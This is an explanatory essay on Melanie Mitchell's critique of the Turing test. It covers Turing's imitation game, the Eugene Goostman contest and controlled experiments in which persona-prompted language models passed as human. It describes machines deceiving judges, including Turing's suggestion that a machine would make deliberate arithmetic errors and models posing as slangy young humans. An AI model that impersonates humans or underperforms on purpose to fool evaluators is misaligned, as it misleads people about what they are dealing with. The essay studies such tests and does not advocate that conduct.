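# Melanie Mitchell's argument that Turing tests measure human credulity

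## Turing's imitation game and Mitchell's argument about it

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that a machine's success in the Turing test can reflect how readily people mistakenly attribute a mind to a machine that talks fluently. She also argues that fluent conversation does not prove general intelligence, even in a fair test.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the "imitation game", now known as the Turing test, in which a judge, conversing by text, tries to tell a machine from a human. AI researchers largely stopped using it as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on human-like intelligence still influences debate about artificial general intelligence, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a notice from an AI research centre at Cambridge. Mitchell made her case in "The Turing test and our shifting conceptions of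 intelligence", an essay published in *Science* on August 15, 2024. By then chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) had made Turing's thought experiment a practical question.

### The rules

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a version of the imitation game without a machine. A man and a woman, labelled X and Y, sit apart from a judge (Turing's "interrogator") and type answers to the judge's questions. The judge has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge. In Turing's example, he says his hair is shingled, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can say the same. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the judge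 will be wrong as often as before.

Later researchers mostly dropped the man and the woman. The usual modern form is the three-player test, in which a judge questions a machine and a human (the foil) and tries to pick the human, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the simpler two-player test, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human or machine. Turing pointed out that examiners already used this version, under the name of viva voce, to discover whether a student understood something or had learnt it "parrot fashion".

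Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the game because he saw no good way to answer it. If the meaning of "think" lies in how people use the word, he reasoned, then an opinion poll would settle the matter, which is absurd. The game offers a question that can be tested. The judge can't see or hear the players but can ask them about almost anything. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of thirty seconds, the answer given for the sum is 105621, but the correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he says later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would expose it. The rules therefore allow the machine to pretend, and critics have objected to this ever since.

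Turing also raised the objection that a machine might lose the game because it thinks very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, and his only answer was that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. So by his own account, losing is weak evidence that a machine can't think. Mitchell disputes the idea that playing well is strong evidence that it can.

### A forecast that people took for a pass mark

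The best-known number in the paper comes from a prediction that Turing presents as his own belief. He wrote that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would therefore deceive the judge at least 30 per cent of the time.

This was a prediction for about the year 2000. Turing never made it the condition for passing, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* when the promoters of a chatbot contest treated it as one. It would be an odd condition, because a judge who is right seven times in ten can still identify the machine much more reliably than by guessing. The question Turing built into the rules was whether the judge errs as often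 with the machine as with the man, and he attached no percentage to it. He ended the passage by defending conjecture, which he thought harmless as long as the writer labels it as such.

Turing's forecast concerns an average judge and allows five minutes of questioning. Contest rules based on the forecast include both conditions, which are the ones Mitchell objects to.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to play a psychotherapist, is the standard example of human credulity. It used very simple methods. It looked for keywords, repeated the user's words with the pronouns changed, and gave a stock phrase or a vague reply when nothing else fitted. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) describes these tricks and adds that later contest entrants also relied on them, often with a character whose oddities excused the program's failures. The therapist role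 excused some of ELIZA's failures in a similar way, since a therapist may answer every remark with a question.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding because it converses. In her 2021 Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, Mitchell wrote that Turing had underestimated how easily machines fool humans. She added that ELIZA fooled some users who knew they were typing to a machine.

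A judge who fails a Turing test mistakes a program for a person, whereas ELIZA's users knew they were talking to a program and were mistaken about what it understood. Mitchell treats the ELIZA effect as a reason to distrust the judge's verdict. This inference is plausible, because a person who sees understanding in a keyword program has lost one of the main ways to tell the two players apart. But only an experiment can show how often judges actually take ELIZA for a human. Gonçalves (2025), of Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, does not accept the inference. He holds that Weizenbaum co-opted Turing's test, and he counts the complaint about the ELIZA effect among six common criticisms that he considers unfair to Turing.

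### The argument, premise by premise

Mitchell's 2024 essay contains two arguments that readers easily run together. One is about procedure:

1. People readily credit anything that converses fluently with a mind.
2. A judge with a few minutes and no practice in exposing machines has little besides fluency to go on.
3. A machine can therefore win such judges over without being intelligent, and a test of this design measures their gullibility.

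The other is about principle, and it would stand even if the judges were experts with all day to ask their questions:

4. Distinguished researchers once took mastery of chess for a mark of general intelligence, and a machine then mastered chess without having any.
5. In the human brain, the network that handles language is largely separate from the networks that handle reasoning.
6. Fluency can therefore come apart from thought, and a machine that converses like a person may still lack general intelligence.

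Her conclusion is that a pass does not settle whether a machine is intelligent in the general way that people are.

Better experiments, with longer conversations and practised judges, could at least partly answer the argument about procedure. The format also matters. In a two-player test, a judge who believes everyone is human will pass the machine every time. In a three-player test, the same judge has to reject someone, so believing everyone can raise the machine's score only to 50 per cent. A perfect imitation would also score 50 per cent, so an experimenter needs a further check to distinguish a convincing machine from a poor judge, such as a weak program that a competent judge ought to catch.

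No change of procedure touches the argument from principle. It depends on how well chess and neuroscience support it.

### How much chess and neuroscience prove

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

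Deep Blue is a good counterexample to the rule that if a skill requires general intelligence in people, it must also require it in machines. But the analogy between chess and conversation is weaker than it looks. Chess is a closed game with fixed moves, while the judge in Turing's test may ask about anything, and one of Turing's own sample questions is a chess problem. If a program can do only one narrow thing well, the judge can change the subject. Deep Blue is therefore a reason for caution about conversation, but it doesn't give much reason to think that machines will master conversation without general intelligence.

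Defenders of AI reply that people from 1995 would call today's systems humanlike in intelligence, and that critics change the standard whenever the machines improve. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports this reply from a friend of the writer. The complaint has some force, but Newell, Simon and Hofstadter were wrong about chess, and it is fair to correct a mistake. Critics should still explain which achievements would count.

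Mitchell described a case involving expert judges in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll (Carroll, in *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*). The composer David Cope had written a program that imitated Chopin by fairly simple statistical pattern matching. Hofstadter, who supervised Mitchell's doctorate, tried one of its pieces on a group of music theorists and composers at the Eastman School of Music, and they could not tell which piece was the real Chopin. If the story is a fair guide, replacing inexpert judges with experts helps less than one would hope, at least where the judges can only listen and cannot ask the composer anything.

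The neuroscience comes from Evelina Fedorenko, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her colleagues. They use a brain scanner to locate each volunteer's language network, looking for areas that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonsense words. Those areas show little activity when the same volunteer does arithmetic or solves logic puzzles, and other networks become active instead. Studies of patients are consistent with this, as some people who have lost almost all language after a stroke can still do sums and reason through problems.

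This finding about people is solid, but it bears less directly on Mitchell's claim. She needs evidence of language without thought, and the stroke patients show only that thought can survive the loss of language. The scans come closer, since they show a system that handles sentences and takes little part in reasoning. But the judge in a Turing test asks for more than sentences. In the viva voce that Turing imagines, the examiner suggests replacing Shakespeare's "summer's day" with "a winter's day", and the student replies that nobody wants that comparison. When the examiner brings up Christmas, the student answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A person who gives that answer is using a good deal besides the language network. A language model also does not inherit the brain's separation of language from reasoning. A similar separation may or may not form in training, and scans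 of human volunteers cannot show whether it does.

The argument from principle therefore has some support, but only enough to show that it is unsafe to infer general intelligence from fluency. That support does not show that any particular machine talks without thinking.

### Which thesis Mitchell holds

People attribute both a strong and a weak claim to Mitchell. The strong claim is that passing the test shows only that the judges are credulous. The weak one is that passing is evidence of something, but not conclusive proof of general intelligence.

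In *Science*, Mitchell writes of gullibility when discussing the 2014 contest in which Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a teenager, convinced a third of the judges that it was human. She does not extend this judgment to GPT-4, the OpenAI model that judges in a controlled study often took for a human. She says more cautiously that fluency in natural language, like skill at chess, may not be conclusive proof of general intelligence.

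Her other writings show the same difference, and some change over time. Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, wrote that forms of the test had been "passed repeatedly by dumb chatbots", from ELIZA to bots on Facebook and Twitter. That is close to the strong thesis, but it is about crude programs. With GPT-2, a language model of that year, she asked whether it relied on gimmicks or had caught some glimmer of meaning before deciding that it had no model of the world at all. By 2026 she had softened this view, writing in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that the appearance of understanding does not mean that language models understand "as humans do", and that whatever models of the world they may have are not like ours. This leaves room for another kind of understanding, which the strong thesis rules out.

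### From the Turing test to Clever Hans

Nearly two years after ChatGPT's release, Mitchell also said in *Beyond Turing* (Communications of the ACM) that people had taken Turing's idea "too literally." She said he meant his game as a way to think about machine intelligence, not as a well-defined test. The 1950 paper mostly supports her reading. Turing considers running the experiment immediately, with several judges and statistics on their answers, but sets the idea aside because his question concerns imaginable computers rather than existing ones. His friend Robin Gandy remembered the paper as "propaganda" more than philosophy, a remark Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to it. Turing's mention of statistics does show, however, that he had pictured the game as an experiment.

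She told the same magazine that language models had not passed. That remark is now out of date. Gonçalves wrote in November 2025 that such models now enable machines to pass, so the argument from principle can no longer draw support from their failures. Her further remarks in Communications of the ACM hold up better because they do not depend on a score. She said that intelligence is a spectrum, that computers already do some intelligent things, and that many aspects of human-level intelligence are invisible to the people who have it. While promoting her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, she had similarly told Carroll that "human-level intelligence" is ill-defined. If so, no test can certify human-level AI (AI that matches a typical human across a broad range of tasks) until someone specifies what the term covers.

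Mitchell's fullest alternative is a set of six principles for assessing machine cognition. She presented them on December 4, 2025, in a keynote lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and wrote them up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She advises researchers to watch for their own anthropomorphic biases, to doubt hypotheses and run control experiments, to vary the test items, to ask how a system gets its answers, to separate performance from competence, and to study failures. Psychologists who study babies and animals routinely do most of this.

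Mitchell lists the assessor's own bias first. She illustrates it with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot, all smiling. The baby is probably happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror, and the robot's is the output of a program that has classified somebody's face. The ELIZA effect is the same reflexive bias applied to chatbots, and she says it misleads scientists too.

Mitchell illustrates control experiments with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out answers to sums with his hoof. Observers suspected a hoax until Hans performed with his trainer absent, and an official study in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. He had been using small, involuntary changes in the questioner's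 expression to tell when to stop tapping. Pfungst could not suppress these cues himself, even though he knew about them and tried to keep his face still.

In a Turing test, as with Hans, the person asking the questions may supply the intelligence that he then credits to the one answering. Pfungst's explanation of Hans does not carry over to language models, because a model can answer a question whose answer the judge does not know, which Hans never could. Pfungst's habit of looking for rival explanations is still useful, however. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell described a modern counterpart to Hans, an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams well. It could still do so when researchers withheld the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

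High scores can hide a lack of competence for a long time. In a study of visual puzzles that Mitchell describes, her group asked three advanced models to state the rule behind each solution. When the models' solutions were right, their rules matched the intended one about 70 per cent of the time, against about 90 per cent for humans. Conversely, a system may have an ability but fail to show it because of an unrelated demand of the task. Turing had the same worry about his game, and allowed that a thinking machine might lose it.

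In the same Quanta Magazine interview, recorded in July 2026, Mitchell extended the chess comparison to mathematics. AI had recently solved the unit distance problem, a long-standing question from the mathematician Paul Erdős, by joining two parts of mathematics in an unexpected way. She was willing to call that creative. She asked whether success in pure mathematics means that machines are on their way to taking over other fields, or whether the skill will stay confined to mathematics, as it did with chess in 1997. She left the question open, but said that solving all of Erdős's problems would not give the average person reason to fear for their job.

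## The 2014 contest won by the chatbot Eugene Goostman

Mitchell's remark about gullibility concerns a contest between five chatbots at the Royal Society in London on June 6 and 7, 2014. The winner, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. In its press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the University of Reading announced that the program had convinced 33 per cent of the judges that it was human, and that a computer had therefore passed Turing's test for the first time. The following year, the organisers published the ten decisive transcripts and the judges' verdicts, which do not fully support the announcement.

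### Five minutes for two conversations

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, and his colleague Huma Shah ran the event as a three-player test, which they describe in *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015). Thirty judges and 30 human foils took part. Each judge played five games, meeting each program once and a different foil each time, so each program played 30 games. In each game, the judge saw two conversations side by side and had five minutes for both, or about two and a half minutes per partner. Judges could ask about anything. The organisers told the foils to be themselves, but not to reveal who they were.

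Very little conversation fits into that time. In the ten games that decided the result, no judge sent more than nine messages to either partner, and some sent only three or four.

The judges were not especially naive. Warwick and Shah (2016) report in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* that the panel included a Fellow of the Royal Society and three university professors, and they admit that it was better educated than the "average" judge in Turing's forecast. One judge who mistook Eugene for a human was a robotics expert.

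### How the program worked

Eugene Goostman dates from 2001 and is mainly the work of the programmers Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko. It used ELIZA's methods but presented itself as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy to excuse its failures. Veselov said in the press release that a boy of that age can claim to know anything, but nobody expects him to know everything. The character's nationality also excused the chatbot's bad English.

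The transcripts show some of the program's methods. One judge opened with "greeting!" and one second later the program told him to calm down. When he wrote that he worked in a curry stall, again with an exclamation mark, it asked him not to shout. The exclamation marks apparently triggered both replies. The program also relied heavily on changing the subject. In all ten games that counted in its favour, it asked the judge about their job or home.

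Scott Aaronson tried a version of the program online and asked it questions that any 13-year-old could answer. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, it replied that it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" Two questions later it gave the same answer about an ant.

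Two of the ten judges asked the human foil a trick question, but none asked Eugene one. One of the two asked how many left hands her partner had. The foil replied, "The same as right hands", and the judge marked the foil as a machine, with 20 points out of 100 for humanlike conversation.

The character seems to have helped, though not quite as Veselov described. Warwick and Shah play down its importance because the program seldom explained who it was supposed to be. But of the six judges who called Eugene human, four thought it was a non-native speaker of English and only two thought it was a teenager. The broken English was enough by itself, because these judges took it as a sign of a foreigner when it could equally have been a sign of a machine.

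### What ten out of thirty means

The organisers had told the judges that one partner was human and the other a machine. The score sheet nevertheless let them mark each partner separately as human, machine or unsure, and four judges called both partners human. Warwick and Shah discuss the verdicts judge by judge, which gives these totals for Eugene's 30 games:

| Verdict | Eugene Goostman | Foil in the same game |
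|---|---|---|
| Human | 6 | 23 |
| Unsure | 4 | 2 |
| Machine | 20 | 5 |

The program convinced six judges that it was human. The organisers also counted four unsure judges as fooled, which brought their total to ten. The pass rate is ordinarily the share of games in which a judge takes the machine for a human, and by that measure the program's was 20 per cent.

Even if the figure of ten is correct, 30 judges are a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 19 to 51 per cent (by Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples). The contest therefore cannot show that the program's true rate was above 30 per cent. A program with a true rate of 25 per cent would still fool ten or more judges out of 30 about one time in five. The press release set the threshold at more than 30 per cent, and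 nine judges would have been exactly 30 per cent, so the claim of a historic milestone depended on a single verdict. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!* (Shah, 2014) reports that the same program scored 29.17 per cent at Bletchley Park in 2012, and chance could easily account for the difference between the two results.

The interval just reaches 50 per cent, but this is not evidence that Eugene could have been indistinguishable from a human, because judges could call both partners human or decline to decide. The foils are a better benchmark, since a perfect imitation would be called human about as often as they were. Judges called the foils human in 23 of 30 games and Eugene in six.

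The verdicts also allow an estimate of what a forced choice would have produced. The judge rated the foil as more human than Eugene in 20 games and less human in three. The other seven were ties, in which both partners got the same verdict. If the ties had split evenly, the judges would have picked Eugene in about 22 per cent of the games, below both Turing's forecast and 50 per cent. The score would have reached 33 per cent only if every tie had gone Eugene's way.

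### The organisers' defence

Warwick and Shah answer that they followed Turing's words. Turing gives figures for the game only in his forecast, and in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (2015) they treat those figures as the rules. They admit that the passage reads more like a prediction.

They have better support in a 1952 radio discussion, where Turing did speak of passing and said that the machine must take in "a considerable portion of a jury" whose members are not experts on machines. This standard is lower than parity with a human, and it counts against critics who insist on expert judges. A third of a panel might well be a considerable portion, but a judge who answers "unsure" has not been taken in by the pretence.

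The organisers count such answers because they treat anything other than a correct identification as wrong. A count more generous to the program would require judges to identify both the human and the machine correctly, and by that standard 13 of the 30 judges, or 43 per cent, failed. Warwick and Shah rejected that count because it would credit a machine for the hidden human's failure to seem human, including in games where the judge had correctly identified the machine.

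Under their rule, as they point out, a machine could pass by saying nothing. Cleverbot, another of the five programs, sent no reply in one game because of a technical fault. The judge typed six messages, among them "silence is golden", and marked the partner "unsure", which counted as a point for Cleverbot. Cleverbot scored in only two of its 30 games, so half its points apparently came from the fault.

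Warwick and Shah defend the five-minute limit partly by quoting Turing and partly by arguing that conversational programs were not ready for anything longer. The second reason is poor because it fits the difficulty of the test to the contestants' abilities. Warwick and Shah also concede that a machine would probably not have fooled 30 per cent of a jury of 12 experts.

Warwick and Shah are surprisingly close to Mitchell on what passing the test means. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, had objected that the test could not have been passed because human-level AI was still very far off. Warwick and Shah reply that the test has never measured human-level intelligence, only the ability to hold a short conversation in a human manner. That position is reasonable, but by that standard the pass was much less of a milestone than the press release claimed.

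### The critics

Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who has written a book on the test, rejected the claim within days. In his view, a machine passes when judges do no better than chance at identifying it as a machine in open-ended conversation, and these judges had identified Eugene about two times in three. He also thought the program was no better than many earlier chatbots. He thought ELIZA had arguably fulfilled Turing's forecast in the 1960s, which would make the forecast a very low bar.

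Aaronson's main objection was that Eugene could produce nothing close to the quality of conversation in Turing's sample viva voce. Veselov did not really disagree. According to Aaronson, he said that the conditions of the contest had made it simpler and that there had been no scientific breakthrough.

Warwick and Shah fairly reply that people who tested Eugene online already knew they were talking to a program, which made it much easier to spot. In 2008 an Oxford philosopher and his students took part in nine games and afterwards wrote that telling the players apart had been easy, though they had got only five right. Aaronson's conversation therefore shows that simple questions expose Eugene, but not how many judges would think to ask them.

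Bennie Mols, a science writer and one of the 30 judges, described in Communications of the ACM (2014) how he identified one of the five chatbots within the standard five minutes. He asked for its opinion of the Turing test and of the situation in Ukraine, and noticed that the answers were evasive. Then a long reply that mentioned "my makers" appeared too quickly for anyone to have typed it. Mols knew how chatbots work and which questions they handle badly.

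### The Loebner Prize

The New York businessman Hugh Loebner had funded a contest of this kind since 1991. At the first one, the organisers restricted each conversation to a single topic. Shieber (1994), who had served as a referee, found this rule problematic in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, and later contests dropped it. Every year the program that the judges found most human won a small prize, but a silver medal and $25,000 were reserved for one that could fool half the judges by text (International Herald Tribune, 2001). No program had won the silver medal when the contest lapsed after 2019.

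The higher threshold is the clearest difference from the Royal Society event. The judges were often better qualified too, and Discover describes one panel of journalists, computer scientists, philosophy professors and other academics. In some years they had more than twenty minutes per game. But the 2008 contest, held at the University of Reading, used five-minute conversations, and TechNewsWorld reported that the winner, Elbot, convinced a quarter of the judges and came close to passing. A similar result was treated as a near miss in 2008 and a milestone in 2014, largely because of where the organisers and reporters set the threshold.

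However, a higher threshold does not make a chatbot contest good science. Shieber compared trying to reach AI by fooling ever more naive people to trying to achieve powered flight by jumping higher on a pogo stick. The Loebner Prize encouraged the same tricks as the 2014 event for nearly thirty years, although it did not count them as a pass.

### How far the contest supports Mitchell

The best evidence for Mitchell's argument about procedure comes from Elbot, another 2014 competitor, whose character was openly a robot. It told one judge that its name was E7 and that it couldn't change the engraving, and she marked it "unsure". Judges failed to identify it as a machine in eight of its 30 games, only two fewer than for Eugene. If a self-declared robot can do almost as well as the winner, the score depends heavily on the judges and the marking scheme.

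The transcripts also suggest that some judges, who had little time, gave credit for liveliness, as Mitchell's account of fluency would predict. Warwick and Shah repeatedly remark that the human foil's conversation was dull and that Eugene's was livelier.

"Gullibility" is still a rough description. Twenty of the 30 judges identified Eugene as a machine, and 17 of them also identified the foil correctly. Most of the other ten were hesitating or had called both partners human, and only two mistook the program for the human and the human for the program. A different score sheet would have prevented some of these errors without making the judges less credulous.

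In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus extends this verdict to the Turing test itself, calling it a test of human gullibility. The 2014 contest cannot support so general a claim. The short conversations, generous marking and judges' failure to ask simple questions are obvious explanations for Eugene's score. An experimenter can remove each of these by allowing more time, requiring judges to choose between human and machine, and including a program as weak as ELIZA to check that the judges are paying attention. If a machine still does well under those conditions, as language models later did, its success needs another explanation.

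## Controlled experiments with language models and human judges

A controlled Turing test needs to show whether a machine passes because it is convincing or because the judges are gullible, so it usually includes ELIZA for comparison. If judges reject ELIZA but accept a language model, credulity alone can't explain the language model's score. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run a series of experiments based on this comparison since 2023.

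### Two-player tests in 2023 and 2024

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen ran the test on a public website and recruited players through social media. Each judge chatted with one partner for up to five minutes and then had to say whether it was a human or a machine. Over 4,730 games, judges called the human partners human 66 per cent of the time and ELIZA human 22 per cent of the time. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6 to 49.7 per cent, depending on its prompt.

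The most successful prompt was a persona prompt, which told GPT-4 to play a young, sassy and laconic human who typed mostly in lowercase, spelled poorly and admitted to being bad at maths. Picking the best of many prompts tends to overstate how well the winner performs, but this one played 855 games, so luck probably had little effect. Some of the human foils also amused themselves by pretending to be machines, which may have lowered the human score. Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous.

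Judges took ELIZA for a person 22 per cent of the time, more often than any version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Some judges reasoned that ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI, so it must be a person. The 22 per cent therefore isn't a pure measure of the ELIZA effect, because these judges saw no understanding in the program.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, repeated the game under tighter control. They registered their hypotheses in advance and hired 500 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each person played once, either as a foil or as a judge. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54 per cent of games, GPT-3.5 in 50 per cent, ELIZA in 22 per cent and the human foils in 67 per cent.

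In her *Science* essay, Mitchell objected to this study's format, a five-minute chat with a single partner, and to its pass mark. Jones and Bergen had decided that a machine would pass if judges did no better than chance at spotting it but better than chance at spotting ELIZA. GPT-4 met this standard, since the 95 per cent interval around its score runs from 44 to 63 per cent.

But chance is an awkward standard in a two-player test, because judges need not call half their partners human. They called real people human only 67 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for GPT-4, a statistically significant difference. Contrary to the paper's title, the judges as a group could tell GPT-4 from a human, though only slightly. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right in about 57 per cent of games. Jones told Communications of the ACM that it is unclear what score a chatbot would need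 to win. He said real people scored low because players expect so much of the models that they suspect a human is just a human-sounding machine.

Jones and Bergen predicted that GPT-4 would do better than GPT-3.5 in their Turing test, but they found no significant difference. GPT-4 was much stronger on most other tests, so the Turing test was not very sensitive to whatever made it stronger.

### The three-player test

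Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, moved to Turing's own form of the game. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Judges held two conversations side by side for five minutes and then had to say which partner was human. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, each took four turns as judge and four as the human foil. The persona this time was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models without a persona were told only to pass as human and given some background information, such as recent news.

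The pass rates over 1,023 games were as follows:

| Machine | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, which means they noticed a difference between the two partners but misread it. The character in the prompt matched their idea of a human better than the actual humans did. People often describe the result as showing that judges couldn't tell GPT-4.5 from a human, but that would have produced a score near 50 per cent.

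The students were harder to fool than the online participants. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this was because they had more in common with the people they questioned, such as knowledge of the campus, and could ask about it. The students also asked more questions about logic and maths, although they did better than the online group with almost every kind of question.

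To see whether more time would help judges, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new online participants and 15-minute conversations. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports pass rates of 59 per cent for GPT-5, 56 per cent for LLaMa-3.1 and 17 per cent for ELIZA. In the five-minute games with online participants, the pass rates had been 65 per cent for LLaMa and 27 per cent for ELIZA. The extra time may therefore have helped the judges somewhat, although the two groups were made up of different people. Both language models still passed more than half the time.

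### How much of the score is credulity

Judges in the 2024 experiment called people human at about three times the rate for ELIZA (67/22), but only 1.24 times the rate for GPT-4 (67/54). If a judge is equally likely to meet a person or a machine, a verdict of "human" will be right 75 per cent of the time when the machine is ELIZA and 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance, when it is GPT-4.

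This is hard to reconcile with the strong thesis that a pass shows only that the judges are credulous, because credulity should have helped ELIZA too. Inattention doesn't explain it either. Even if every judge who passed ELIZA was clicking at random, half of those clicks would land on "human", so 44 per cent of the judges would have to be clicking at random to give ELIZA its 22 per cent. The other 56 per cent would still have called GPT-4 human in 57 per cent of their games, and the foils in 80 per cent.

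Jones and Bergen concede that a sceptic can always ask for a tougher control than ELIZA. The request is fair, since a judge may see through a program from the 1960s and still fall for a cleverer trick. But Eugene Goostman would probably not be much tougher. The organisers of its 2014 test announced a success rate of 33 per cent, which included four judges who were only unsure. The six who called it human were 20 per cent of the panel, a rate close to ELIZA's.

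The best evidence for Mitchell's argument is that the persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points without adding to the model's knowledge or ability to reason. Without the persona, GPT-4.5, one of the most capable models of its day, did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. It scored far higher than ELIZA when the prompt told it to use slang, so the test mostly measures something other than general intelligence.

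The judges' explanations fit this reading. In the 2024 study, 43 per cent of their reasons concerned spelling, tone and other points of style, and only 10 per cent concerned knowledge or reasoning. In the three-player study, judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12 per cent, and some said they could "just tell".

Still, the prompt effect partly reflects the models' conversational ability, not just the judges' gullibility. Turing's game rewards imitation, and a human impostor would also need to know whom to imitate. Staying in character for 15 minutes while a stranger asks about anything takes a flexible command of conversation, which no prompt could give ELIZA. In UC San Diego's account, Bergen suggests that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. On that view, the people who wrote the prompt deserve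 part of the credit for the 73 per cent.

### The clues that judges miss

People who understood language models were better judges in the 2023 study, mainly because those who knew nothing about the subject did worse than everyone else. The effect was absent in the 2024 study and did not appear consistently in the three-player study.

In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones gave 50 students 50 transcripts each of two-player games that other students had played, and asked whether each player's partner was human. Self-reported knowledge of language models again made no difference, and neither did practice. The readers identified ELIZA as a machine 88 per cent of the time. But they called GPT-4o human 84 per cent of the time when it played a persona that used slang and spelled poorly, compared with 73 per cent for real people. They called it human 30 per cent of the time when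 it had a minimal prompt.

Overall, the readers were right 60 per cent of the time and the original judges 64 per cent, which is not a significant difference. This counts slightly against the test, because the judges could follow up suspicious answers, like the examiner in Turing's viva voce, yet gained almost nothing from it. Most of them probably didn't try very hard, since they made small talk, which is a poor way to examine anyone.

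A judge can fail to identify a machine either because its text contains no clues or because the judge overlooks them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues separated these two causes in *Beyond pass or fail*, released in October 2026. They collected short answers written by people, GPT-4 or GPT-5 in response to stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. Then they showed 3,824 people a human answer beside a machine's and asked which was which.

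A simple statistical model, using features such as length, typos and punctuation, could identify the source of 98 per cent of the answers when the machine was GPT-4 and 93 per cent when it was GPT-5. The clues had barely diminished, but human performance fell much further. On a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing, people scored between 1.1 and 1.4 against GPT-4 but only between 0.3 and 0.8 against GPT-5. People noticed that GPT-4 wrote at length. GPT-5's answers were closer to human length and differed more in their punctuation and lack of typos, clues that people used only modestly. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored about 2.

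These were single answers rather than conversations, but *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in transcripts from the three-player study. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, correctly told the human from the machine in 89 per cent of 557 games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 per cent. The human judges were right in 55 per cent. Their accuracy was 69 per cent when the machine had no persona and 40 per cent when it had one. Claude's fell from 96 to 59 per cent, so a persona prompt also works on a judge that is presumably neither lonely nor prone to wishful thinking. GPTZero's accuracy on the language models hardly changed.

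So the imitation looks perfect in large part because the judges fail to use the evidence they have. This supports Mitchell's complaint about procedure, but it doesn't show that the machines lack intelligence. A judge can use punctuation to tell who wrote a sentence, but not whether the writer understood it. Turing hid the players from the judge to keep similarly irrelevant differences, such as the sound of a voice, from deciding the game.

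### Games without a clock

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They considered the five-minute limit a misreading of Turing, and thought Jones and Bergen's young, misspelling persona strongly resembled Eugene Goostman. They ran a three-player test with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. All but one of the 37 judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, taking about 14 minutes on average. The team also ran Turing's original version with a man and a woman, and only 16 of 37 judges identified the man, so the machine failed badly by Turing's own comparison.

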